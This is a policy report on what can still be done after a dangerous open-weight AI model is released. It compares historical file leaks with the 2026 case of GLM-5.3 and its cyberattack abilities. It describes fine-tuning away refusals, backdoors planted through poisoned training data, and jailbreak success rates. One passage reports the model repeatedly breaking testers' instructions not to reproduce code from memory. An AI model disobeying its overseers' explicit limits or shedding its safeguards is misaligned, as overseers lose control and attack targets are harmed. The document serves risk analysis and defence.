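# Response options after an openly released AI model is found dangerous

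## What does it mean to find a released model dangerous, and why can it not be recalled?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has put its weights on the internet for anyone to download. The weights are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, study it, change it and pass it on without asking the developer. If the model later proves dangerous, for instance because it can write working cyberattacks, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Websites can still take the model down, developers and governments can warn people about it, the developer can offer a safer replacement, and defenders can repair whatever it can attack, but these measures are only partial. How well they work became a practical question in autumn 2026 with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model able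 to build cyberattacks.

Many of the best-known AI products, including ChatGPT, run instead on closed models. The weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send requests and get answers back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to releases that include the weights, the training data and the code. Recall depends on whether the weights have left the developer's computers. Most models past that point are open-weight but not open-source in the strict sense, because their developers do not release the training data and code.

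OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is an example of an open release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has 116.8 billion weights, which take up 60.8 GiB and fit on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. People download the weights from a hub, a website that stores and distributes models, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Those who lack the hardware can use a hosting provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. Many people use a derivative, a changed copy, instead of the original. Someone may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) or compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. Users call a model "abliterated" if someone has removed its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

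### One rollback that worked and one that nobody could have made

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a closed model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed. The rollout finished on Friday, and by Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Users did not have to do anything, and none had a copy of the withdrawn version.

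In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare this episode with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. (This is not a count of users, since one company's servers may download the same files many times.) OpenAI's tests before release put gpt-oss-120b below the company's thresholds for "High" capability, and no emergency followed. But if a later test had come out differently, the company could not have repeated what it did with GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that, after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the model to get past its refusals, and the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. It could have deleted its own page on Hugging Face, but other copies would have remained, including Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* on the same hub,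 the version in NVIDIA's catalogue, and the version from LM Studio (a program for running models on one's own computer), whose page shows 2 million downloads.

The most obvious reason a released model cannot be recalled is that downloaded copies work without any connection to the developer. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no wholesale rollback of existing copies is possible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.3, add that one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and upload the result for people without that skill to download and run. Deleting the original does not affect that version. The developer also cannot see what happens to the files. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that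 after launch the maker of a closed model can update the filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the model down. All of these depend on requests passing through computers that the developer controls. Unlike a car maker, which can write to the registered owners of cars with a faulty brake, the developer of an open model has no register of who holds it, and those who do hear of a corrected version need not install it.

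Researchers have looked for ways to build an off switch into a model before release, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising in concept, but nobody has yet shown them working on a frontier-size model. They also would not affect the unencrypted files that people already have.

### What counts as a finding

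The weights in a published file do not change, but people learn more about the model and sometimes change the tools they attach to it. Several different kinds of discovery can start a response, and they vary in how much they prove and in who would want to keep using the model afterwards.

Testers may show that the model has a dangerous capability. Attackers can modify a model with open weights, so testers need to know what it could do after modification. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, once for biology and once for hacking, and tested the results. Outsiders can also run tests after release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes how researchers using OCCULT, a test framework from the American organisation MITRE, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered over 90% of a set of questions on offensive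 hacking. This is limited evidence of danger, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model that knows about attacks may not be able to carry them out. A model that does well in safety tests before release may also still be dangerous. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

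A second kind of discovery is that the safeguards fail. This is unsurprising on its own, because current methods of making safeguards resist tampering are weak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) notes that a few dozen training examples can undo them within minutes. The failure matters when the developer's case for release relied on the safeguard, or when the safeguard was suppressing a dangerous capability. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models, so the same discovery should cause more alarm about a large model than about a small one.

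Actual misuse is more direct evidence of harm, but this evidence tends to be late and fragmentary. In the clearest case, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Harm involving text and code is harder to link to a model. An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with the developer, and De Gregorio observes that tracing an attack to a particular open-weight model is difficult.

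The remaining discoveries concern how the model was built or tampered with. Its training data may contain material that is illegal to hold, such as images of child abuse. The reason to act is then how the developer built the model, whether or not anybody has misused it. Somebody may instead have hidden malware or a backdoor in the model. Malware in a model's files can attack the computer of anyone who loads them. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase or input triggers behaviour that an attacker planted. Research in the 2025 update suggests that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can be enough to create a backdoor. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through several people or organisations before they reach a user, and any of them can insert one.

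Malware and backdoors differ from the other discoveries because they harm the model's user. A company that learns of a backdoor in its model has every reason to stop using it, so a warning can work almost as well as a recall. The hardest cases are those in which the capability that endangers others also makes people want to keep the model, as when a criminal learns that it is good at breaking into computers.

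### What a response can still change

Tse and colleagues write that when a model proves unacceptable after release, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". In practice, people other than the developer must then do much of the work.

The UK AI Security Institute holds that stopping downloads still slows a model's spread to new people, even though it cannot reverse the release. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal by hubs is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but that motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. This seems plausible, but it means removal mostly keeps the model from people who were less likely to do serious damage with it.

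They can also make the model harder to use. Although gpt-oss-120b needs only one graphics processor, the largest open-weight models need far more computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. A hosting provider removes this obstacle for anyone who can pay for access. Its decision to drop a model, or to screen how customers use it, therefore matters most for the models that are hardest to run without a provider.

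Reducing the number of ordinary users can also help, even though most of them mean no harm. Their demand gives hubs and hosting providers a reason to keep offering the model, and the products developers build on it inherit its flaws. The UK AI Security Institute suggests replacing a withdrawn system with a safer version so that the old one falls out of use sooner, though attackers may prefer the old one.

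Finally, defenders can make the model's potential targets less vulnerable, for example by fixing software flaws. This is the only one of these measures that works against a determined attacker who already has the files on a private computer. Tse and colleagues build the same idea into their definition of unacceptable risk, under which whether a capability is tolerable can depend on how ready a society is for it.

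### Counting the incidents a response avoids

To compare these measures, it helps to count. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the risk from AI-assisted hacking into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If the damage per success stays roughly constant, one can leave it out and count incidents:

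incidents = malicious holders × attempts each × chance of success

To find the harm that the model adds, one has to subtract from this what attackers would have achieved anyway with the next-best tool. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI. For a decision about one particular model, another model is often the fairer comparison, in line with the idea of "marginal risk" that Kapoor and colleagues (2024) applied to open releases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests at least one existing open model came close to matching the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, so withdrawing gpt-oss-120b would have taken little away from a would-be attacker. Bengio and colleagues point out a weakness in this argument, which is that the total risk can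 become large even if each release adds only a little.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 malicious people hold a model, each makes 10 attempts in a year, and 1% of attempts succeed. That gives 100 incidents. Suppose also that the number of holders would grow to 1,200 without a response, and that removing the model from hubs would stop this growth completely.

| Response (invented numbers, 10 attempts each) | Malicious holders | Chance of success | Incidents | Incidents avoided |
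|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1% | 120 | – |
| Removal from hubs | 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 20 |
| Repairs that halve the success rate | 1,200 | 0.5% | 60 | 60 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 70 |

If the next-best tool has a success rate of 0.4%, the 200 people who never obtain the model will use that tool instead and cause 8 incidents, so removal avoids 12 incidents rather than the 20 in the table. Repairs still avoid 60, because the 1,200 holders continue to do better with the model than with the alternative. But attackers will change tools if a defence works only against this model and pushes its success rate below 0.4%.

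Timing can reverse the ranking. If removal comes when only 100 of the eventual 1,200 holders have the files, it avoids 110 incidents by the simple count, far more than the repairs do. If it comes at 600 holders, removal and repairs avoid the same number. These figures assume that removal stops every new acquisition, which is optimistic when other copies are in circulation. They also assume that all holders are equally capable, but the people removal deters are probably less capable.

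Real inputs are much less certain than these. Murray and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate the factors for one type of attack, and the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The number of malicious holders is especially hard to estimate for an open-weight model because nobody can see who has the copies.

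## What happened when other dangerous files could not be withdrawn?

People tried to contain dangerous files long before anyone published a capable AI model. Between 1999 and 2017, a stolen hacking tool, a botnet's source code, two ways of unlocking films and plans for a plastic gun spread across the internet. Companies, courts, police and governments responded differently, and enough time has passed to see what each response achieved.

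### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to break into a system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it to attack the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker could use it to take control of a vulnerable computer remotely, without the owner clicking on anything.

In January 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers listed the NSA tools it held. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 March without crediting anyone for reporting it. Engadget, in *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017), suspected that the NSA had known a leak was possible. On 16 March a US government notice, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), urged users to install the update. The Shadow Brokers published the tools on 14 April. Microsoft, in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), said it had already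 patched most of the flaws the tools exploited. A second government notice, CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), warned that software Microsoft no longer supported was particularly at risk.

Defenders therefore had the fix a month before attackers had the exploit, and 59 days before the first large attack. That attack was WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself from machine to machine, and on 12 May it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

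England's health service provides the best account of why the patch did not prevent this. According to the *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, NHS Digital sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking NHS trusts, which run hospitals, to install the update. At least 80 of the 236 trusts still suffered disruption. WannaCry locked staff out of their devices at 34 of them. The other 46 had problems such as having to work on paper after shutting down their systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the health service cancelled more than 19,000 appointments.

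Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, and their owners could have installed the fix at any time in the two months before the attack. Only about 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still ran the older Windows XP, for which Microsoft released no fix until after the attack. Some of these systems were inside MRI scanners that hospital staff could not update themselves. Nobody had both the information and the power to make trusts install the available fixes. The Department of Health had no formal way of finding out whether trusts had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed every one, but it could not order them to change anything. The health service introduced a check only on the day of the attack, when it gave trusts until midnight to confirm that they had installed the fix.

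Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped WannaCry that same day, largely by accident, as he recounts in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He ran a sample of the program, saw that it tried to contact a web address nobody owned, and registered the address, as he routinely did to track malware. It took him several hours to learn what this had done. WannaCry tried to reach the address before encrypting anything and went ahead only if the attempt failed, so once the address existed, each new copy shut down. Hutchins thinks WannaCry's creators never intended an off switch. They were probably trying to detect malware researchers' test environments, some of which answer every web request, even to addresses that do not exist.

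This "kill switch" did not unlock any files, and Hutchins warned that the attackers could delete the check and try again, but it gave organisations more time. The National Audit Office reports that another 92 NHS organisations contacted the address between 15 May and mid-September. Some may have been running security checks, but others probably had infections that would otherwise have locked their machines.

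Anyone who used that time to install the patch was better prepared for 27 June, when NotPetya, a second program built on EternalBlue, appeared. Attackers, whom the US and British governments later identified as the Russian military, had hidden it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. NotPetya destroyed data in Ukraine and then at multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The patch had been available for 105 days when the attack began, but NotPetya also stole passwords from each computer it infected and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could bring down a network of patched ones.

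Microsoft's fix closed the flaw on every machine where it was installed. In the formula for counting incidents, the fix cut the chance of an attack succeeding through this flaw to almost nothing on those machines but left it unchanged on the rest. A program that spreads by itself could still find and infect the unpatched machines.

### Mirai

Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that one operator controls. It consisted mostly of home routers, security cameras and video recorders, and its operators used them to flood websites with so much traffic that they stopped working. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how it spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses and tried to log in with a list of 62 usernames and passwords, many of them factory settings. The botnet took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours,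 in August 2016. On 21 September it flooded KrebsOnSecurity, the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, with 623 gigabits of traffic a second, the largest attack the site had faced.

On 30 September a user called "Anna-senpai" posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. The next day KrebsOnSecurity (2016) quoted the accompanying explanation that internet providers had begun to clean up their networks and the botnet had shrunk from 380,000 devices to about 300,000. Krebs suspected another motive, because malware authors often publish their code when investigators come close, so that theirs are not the only computers where police can find it.

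Three weeks later, on 21 October, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other sites. Mirai's creators were probably not involved. WHYY's *Former Rutgers student, Pa. man plead guilty to creating web-crashing ‘botnet’* reports that prosecutors did not hold them responsible because the code was already public. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the attack to different control servers from those behind the attack on Krebs. By the end of February 2017, they had found 33 separate groups of such servers.

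The new operators added passwords, disguised the program to make it harder to analyse, and in late November began to exploit a flaw in home routers, which briefly raised the total to 600,000 devices. But changes were not necessary for success. The group that attacked Dyn was the largest by one measure, yet its copies of the program showed no sign of development over time.

Remote repairs, where they were possible, reduced the number of infections. The attack through home routers cut off many customers of Deutsche Telekom, which could update their routers automatically and did so quickly. Infections on some other networks fell by 80% or more, probably because the operators intervened. By the end of February, total infections had fallen to about 100,000.

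Arrests came later and did not remove the code from circulation. Police arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom attack in February 2017, and Mirai's three authors pleaded guilty that December. The U.S. Justice Department's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime* lists their sentences as five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution each. The three also helped the FBI with other investigations. Meanwhile, other criminals kept producing variants, and SecurityWeek reported that the security company Fortinet had traced four of them to a single author.

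The Mirai code is still in use. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that Aisuru, then the world's largest botnet, was built on it. In October 2025 Aisuru produced 29.6 terabits of traffic a second, nearly 50 times as much as in the 2016 attack on Krebs. When US authorities shut down Rapper Bot, a competing botnet, in August 2025, other botnets took over its devices.

In March 2026, the US, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru and three other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), a study by the internet-scanning company Censys, found that only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers survived the operation. Four months later, the number of reported servers was more than double what it had been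 before the operation, although Censys cautions that the count relies on public submissions and shows only the direction of change. Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru, split into more than 20 competing botnets.

These operations interrupted attacks, but the vulnerable devices stayed online, where the next attacker could use them. Censys still finds over 500,000 machines running Boa, web server software that its developers abandoned in 2005. The machines' owners usually cannot replace it, because only the manufacturer can issue a new version of the device's built-in software.

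### DVD and Blu-ray decryption

DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs, appeared in October 1999. Film studios relied on the encryption to prevent copying, but it also kept people from playing their own discs on computers running Linux. One of the creators of DeCSS was Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian.

In January 2000 the studios sued the publisher of *2600*, a hacker magazine that had put DeCSS on its website. Judge Lewis Kaplan in New York ordered the magazine to remove the program. It did, but then linked to other sites that had copies, and by July the list had grown to nearly 500. In August Kaplan banned the links too. He admitted being troubled by the objection that his order came too late, but he thought the reasons for making it were stronger, and an appeals court agreed in 2001.

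By then programmers were competing to republish the method in different forms. They printed it on T-shirts, put it into verse, encoded it as a prime number and wrote it in fewer than 500 characters of code. Much of this was a protest against the idea that a court could ban a piece of mathematics. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003. The studios could not fix the encryption, because existing DVD players would not have been able to play new discs that used a different scheme.

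The film studios had more success against businesses. In 2004 a federal court in California ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed the same year. Free copying programs remained easy to find, but American shops did not routinely sell such software.

The successor formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used a system called AACS, which was better able to deal with leaks because the organisation that ran it could stop using an extracted key on future discs. In February 2007 a member of an online forum published such a key, a number only 16 bytes long. The organisation prepared to replace it, and in April sent legal notices to websites that displayed it.

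On 1 May the news site Digg deleted posts containing the decryption key. Its users responded by posting the key over and over until it filled the front page, and that evening Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, gave in and published it himself. A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning. Google's totals are rough, but the increase was so large and fast that the attempt to remove the key almost certainly caused most of it. The attempt may not have led to much more copying of films, because most people who posted the key were protesting and had no use for it, and anyone who wanted to decrypt a disc could have found it in February.

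Replacing the key worked only until others found the next one. When discs with new protection went on sale in late May, a commercial program had already been able to copy them for about a week. The old key still worked on all the older discs, because nobody could change a disc that had already been sold.

### The printable gun

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed parts. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May the State Department sent Wilson a letter telling him to take the files down while it decided whether posting them counted as exporting weapons without a licence. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites such as The Pirate Bay.

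The legal dispute went on for eight years. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its freedom of speech, but failed to get the order suspended. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. The files returned to the company's site in late July. Within days, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement from taking effect, in response to a suit by several states. Wilson then offered to sell the files directly to customers in the United States. An appeals court lifted the block in 2021, but by then responsibility had passed to the Commerce Department, whose rules also require a licence for posting such files online.

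The order kept the best-known publisher from offering the files freely online for most of that time, but any effect on who could print a gun is hard to find. The Liberator was also a poor weapon, and other designers soon published better ones, including a semi-automatic carbine in 2020, so by then it mattered little whether the 2013 files were still available.

### How model weights compare

Weights share features with all of these files, and no single precedent fits them well.

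| File | Does one fix defeat it? | Do changed copies escape a filter? | Size and hardware | Skill to use it | Legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Yes, on each machine that has the patch | Yes, but the patch stops them too | Small; an ordinary computer | Moderate | Security testers |
| Mirai's code | No; variants use new passwords and flaws | Yes | Small; runs on victims' devices | Low | Researchers |
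| DeCSS and the AACS key | No for old discs; briefly for new ones | Yes | A few hundred bytes or less; an ordinary computer | Low, with ready-made software | Many owners of discs |
| Liberator files | No | Yes | Small; a 3D printer | Moderate | Hobbyists |
| Model weights | No, if the danger is a general ability | Yes | Often tens of gigabytes or more; a powerful computer | Varies with the task | Very many |

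EternalBlue depended on one flaw, and one update closed it. The biggest difference with a model that can write exploits is that its user can look for another flaw when somebody repairs the first. Each repair still blocks every attack through that flaw, whether a model or a person wrote the exploit. The lesson from the NHS applies even more strongly to models, because trusts struggled to install one important update in 59 days, despite two alerts, and a capable model could make many updates urgent at once. A government that relies on patching needs to know which organisations have installed which updates, and needs somebody with the power to make them install the rest.

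New discs could use new AACS keys, but discs already sold stayed as they were. Similarly, new software can be written with a dangerous model in mind, but that doesn't change the machines still running Boa. The weakest targets are often those that nobody can update, and a model that becomes public today will remain available for as long as they stay connected.

Filters are likely to work even less well against model weights than they did against DeCSS. Hubs and networks can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the fingerprint but can leave most of its abilities intact. Standard software can compress a model in a few steps, while rewriting DeCSS took a programmer some thought. A filter may still catch people who upload the original under its own name, as many will because they don't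 want to hide it.

Removing model weights from the main hubs might reduce access more than the takedowns of 2000 and 2007 did, because the files are much larger. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are about four billion times the size of the AACS key, which fits in a forum post, so people cannot print them on T-shirts or flood a news site with them. A home connection of 100 megabits a second can download them in about an hour and a half, but distributing them is more expensive. Ten thousand downloads come to some 650 terabytes, which few websites will provide for free. The effect of removal would still be limited, because file-sharing networks divide the work among their users. Meta's LLaMA model spread this way in 2023 after its weights leaked.

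The largest models need expensive processors, which is another obstacle that the older digital files lacked. Mirai ran on its victims' devices, and any computer could run DeCSS. Gun files did require a 3D printer, but the parallel is weak because cheap printers soon became good enough to make guns. Models have also been getting easier to run.

Mirai took little skill to misuse from the day its code appeared, as the success of its unmodified versions suggests. The skill needed to misuse a model depends on the task. Anybody can ask a model a question, but attacking a well-defended company may still take an experienced operator who knows what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong. The skill required can fall after release, because other people can write better tools for directing the model without changing its weights. A developer who correctly judges a model safe because few people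 could misuse it may therefore find that this is no longer true later.

Some of the measures that worked best in the older cases have no equivalent for model weights. WannaCry stopped because every copy contacted the same address, and police could interrupt Aisuru because its devices took orders from servers that authorities could seize. A model running on a private computer contacts no outside server that could be used to stop it. Hutchins's WannaCry switch was also a piece of luck that planners should not count on. Arresting the author is not an option if the developer published the files lawfully, as is usual with open-weight models.

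Whether a file has legitimate users makes the greatest practical difference. Hardly anyone objected when investigators went after Mirai, because ordinary people had no use for it. DeCSS had many honest users, who copied it in protest. Open-weight models have far more, including businesses that depend on them, so an order to remove a popular model could meet the same resistance. But honest users are also the people most likely to heed a warning or obey a court. 321 Studios closed because it was a company with a product to sell. A firm that offers services built on a dangerous model is open to the same pressure, but somebody running a copy at home to break into computers is not.

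## What happened after GLM-5.3 was found able to build cyberattacks?

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, and most of the outside tests came weeks later.

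Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, with a market value of $7 billion. These details come from an assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models. The August warning alone proved little, because a listed company that calls its product too powerful to release immediately is also advertising it.

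### The two-week delay

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 for security work using cyber tasks in controlled environments. During the delay, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners while it tested and strengthened its controls. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for weaknesses, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

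Z.ai said its own scans of real software had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including operating systems and browser engines. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that some of the flaws were about 40 years old and that 1,097 were of medium to high severity. Each flaw needs a fix, which users then have to install. Many NHS trusts had not installed a single important update after 59 days, so two weeks gave defenders very little time.

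In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly justify delaying open weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI had worked with Z.ai on a guide to open-weight risks, so the researcher was not a neutral observer. The report also says that Z.ai claimed to have added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and to have trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

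People who download the weights can run the model without screening or monitoring. The weights include the safety training, but fine-tuning can quickly undo it. The delay therefore postponed the risk more than it reduced it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

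Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Many people had used Flash through OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own. Flash still has 320 billion weights, nearly three times as many as gpt-oss-120b. If compressed as tightly as gpt-oss-120b, it would take up about 167 GiB and need at least three 80 GB graphics processors. A company or a well-funded criminal group can afford that, but few people have such a machine at home.

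Derivatives of GLM-5.3 that no longer refused requests were circulating by 30 September, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an article in The Decoder. A hub has since removed one of these derivatives.

### What the tests measured

Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are different skills. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 level with the best American models at finding flaws and well behind them at attacking. The comparison was with Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards, which only vetted organisations may use. The journalists Baptista and Chen report the scores:

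| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Extra time also helped GLM-5.3 less. With three times as long, it completed 24% more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 36% more.

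The 54.4% ExploitBench score measures the model's combined progress on the test's 41 tasks, not the share of attempts that ended in a working attack. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model could exchange up to 300 rounds of messages with the test environment. For each task, Z.ai pooled everything the model had achieved across three revisions, and then it averaged the results. The chance that a single attempt succeeds could therefore be much lower than the score.

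CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out and too late to influence the decision to release them. It judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which was independent confirmation that Z.ai's warning had been more than marketing.

On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. GLM-5.3 produced a full browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The result is compatible with Z.ai's less favourable figures for GLM-5.3, because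 Z.ai had compared it with the newer Mythos 5.

A 12% success rate is worse for defenders than it may sound, because an attacker can develop an exploit on a private computer, where failures cost money but alert nobody. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 72% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones may all fail. But an attacker who can choose among many flaws needs only one that works. Le Fil IA reports another of Anthropic's results, in which GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. That figure is for one success, and the average cost may be higher when failures are included.

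Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could also benefit from the model.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers decide that a free Chinese rival is unsafe. This conflict of interest matters little for the findings on capability, because Z.ai and CAISI had already said much the same. The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. Developers can keep filters in place only on closed models, so part of the difference would exist between almost any open model and a well-guarded closed one. The bypass rates matter most for people who lack the skill to modify a model, because people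 who can modify it, or who download a modified version from somebody else, don't need a jailbreak.

The security research company Irregular tested the official version in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the 13 test scenarios, which were based partly on real incidents and required the model to plan and carry out an attack through several dependent stages in a simulated network. GLM-5.3 refused none of them, which supports Anthropic's view of the safeguards. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress from a closed model with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so GLM-5.3 was about eight or nine months behind.

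Solving a scenario "at least once" doesn't show how reliable the model is. Reliability matters more here than with browser exploits, because a failed attempt inside a real company's network may set off an alarm. The model also failed every attempt at ten of the 13 scenarios. But an experienced attacker could step in where it got stuck, so these results may understate what a person and the model can do together.

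Irregular's other tests give a reason to doubt some of the high scores for finding flaws. The researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory, either as an early clue or as support for something it had already found. Knowing the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, but it should help less with a flaw that was already in the original. CyberGym uses known vulnerabilities, so memory might have raised scores there too, for closed models as much as for GLM-5.3. The scenarios in simulated networks were a separate test.

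The researchers explicitly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. This puts the model's own users at risk, because a company that lets GLM-5.3 search its systems for weaknesses cannot assume that it will follow instructions. Irregular advised organisations to test whether it does before giving it more freedom.

News outlets including AsiaOne reported Irregular's results on 29 October, in AsiaOne's case in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The next day Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By then two governments' institutes, a competitor, a security company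 and the developer agreed that the model was unusually capable at hacking.

### Whether the harm arrived

People still disagreed about how much damage such a model would do in practice. The argument had begun in April, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Claude Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, and Anthropic wrote that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread.

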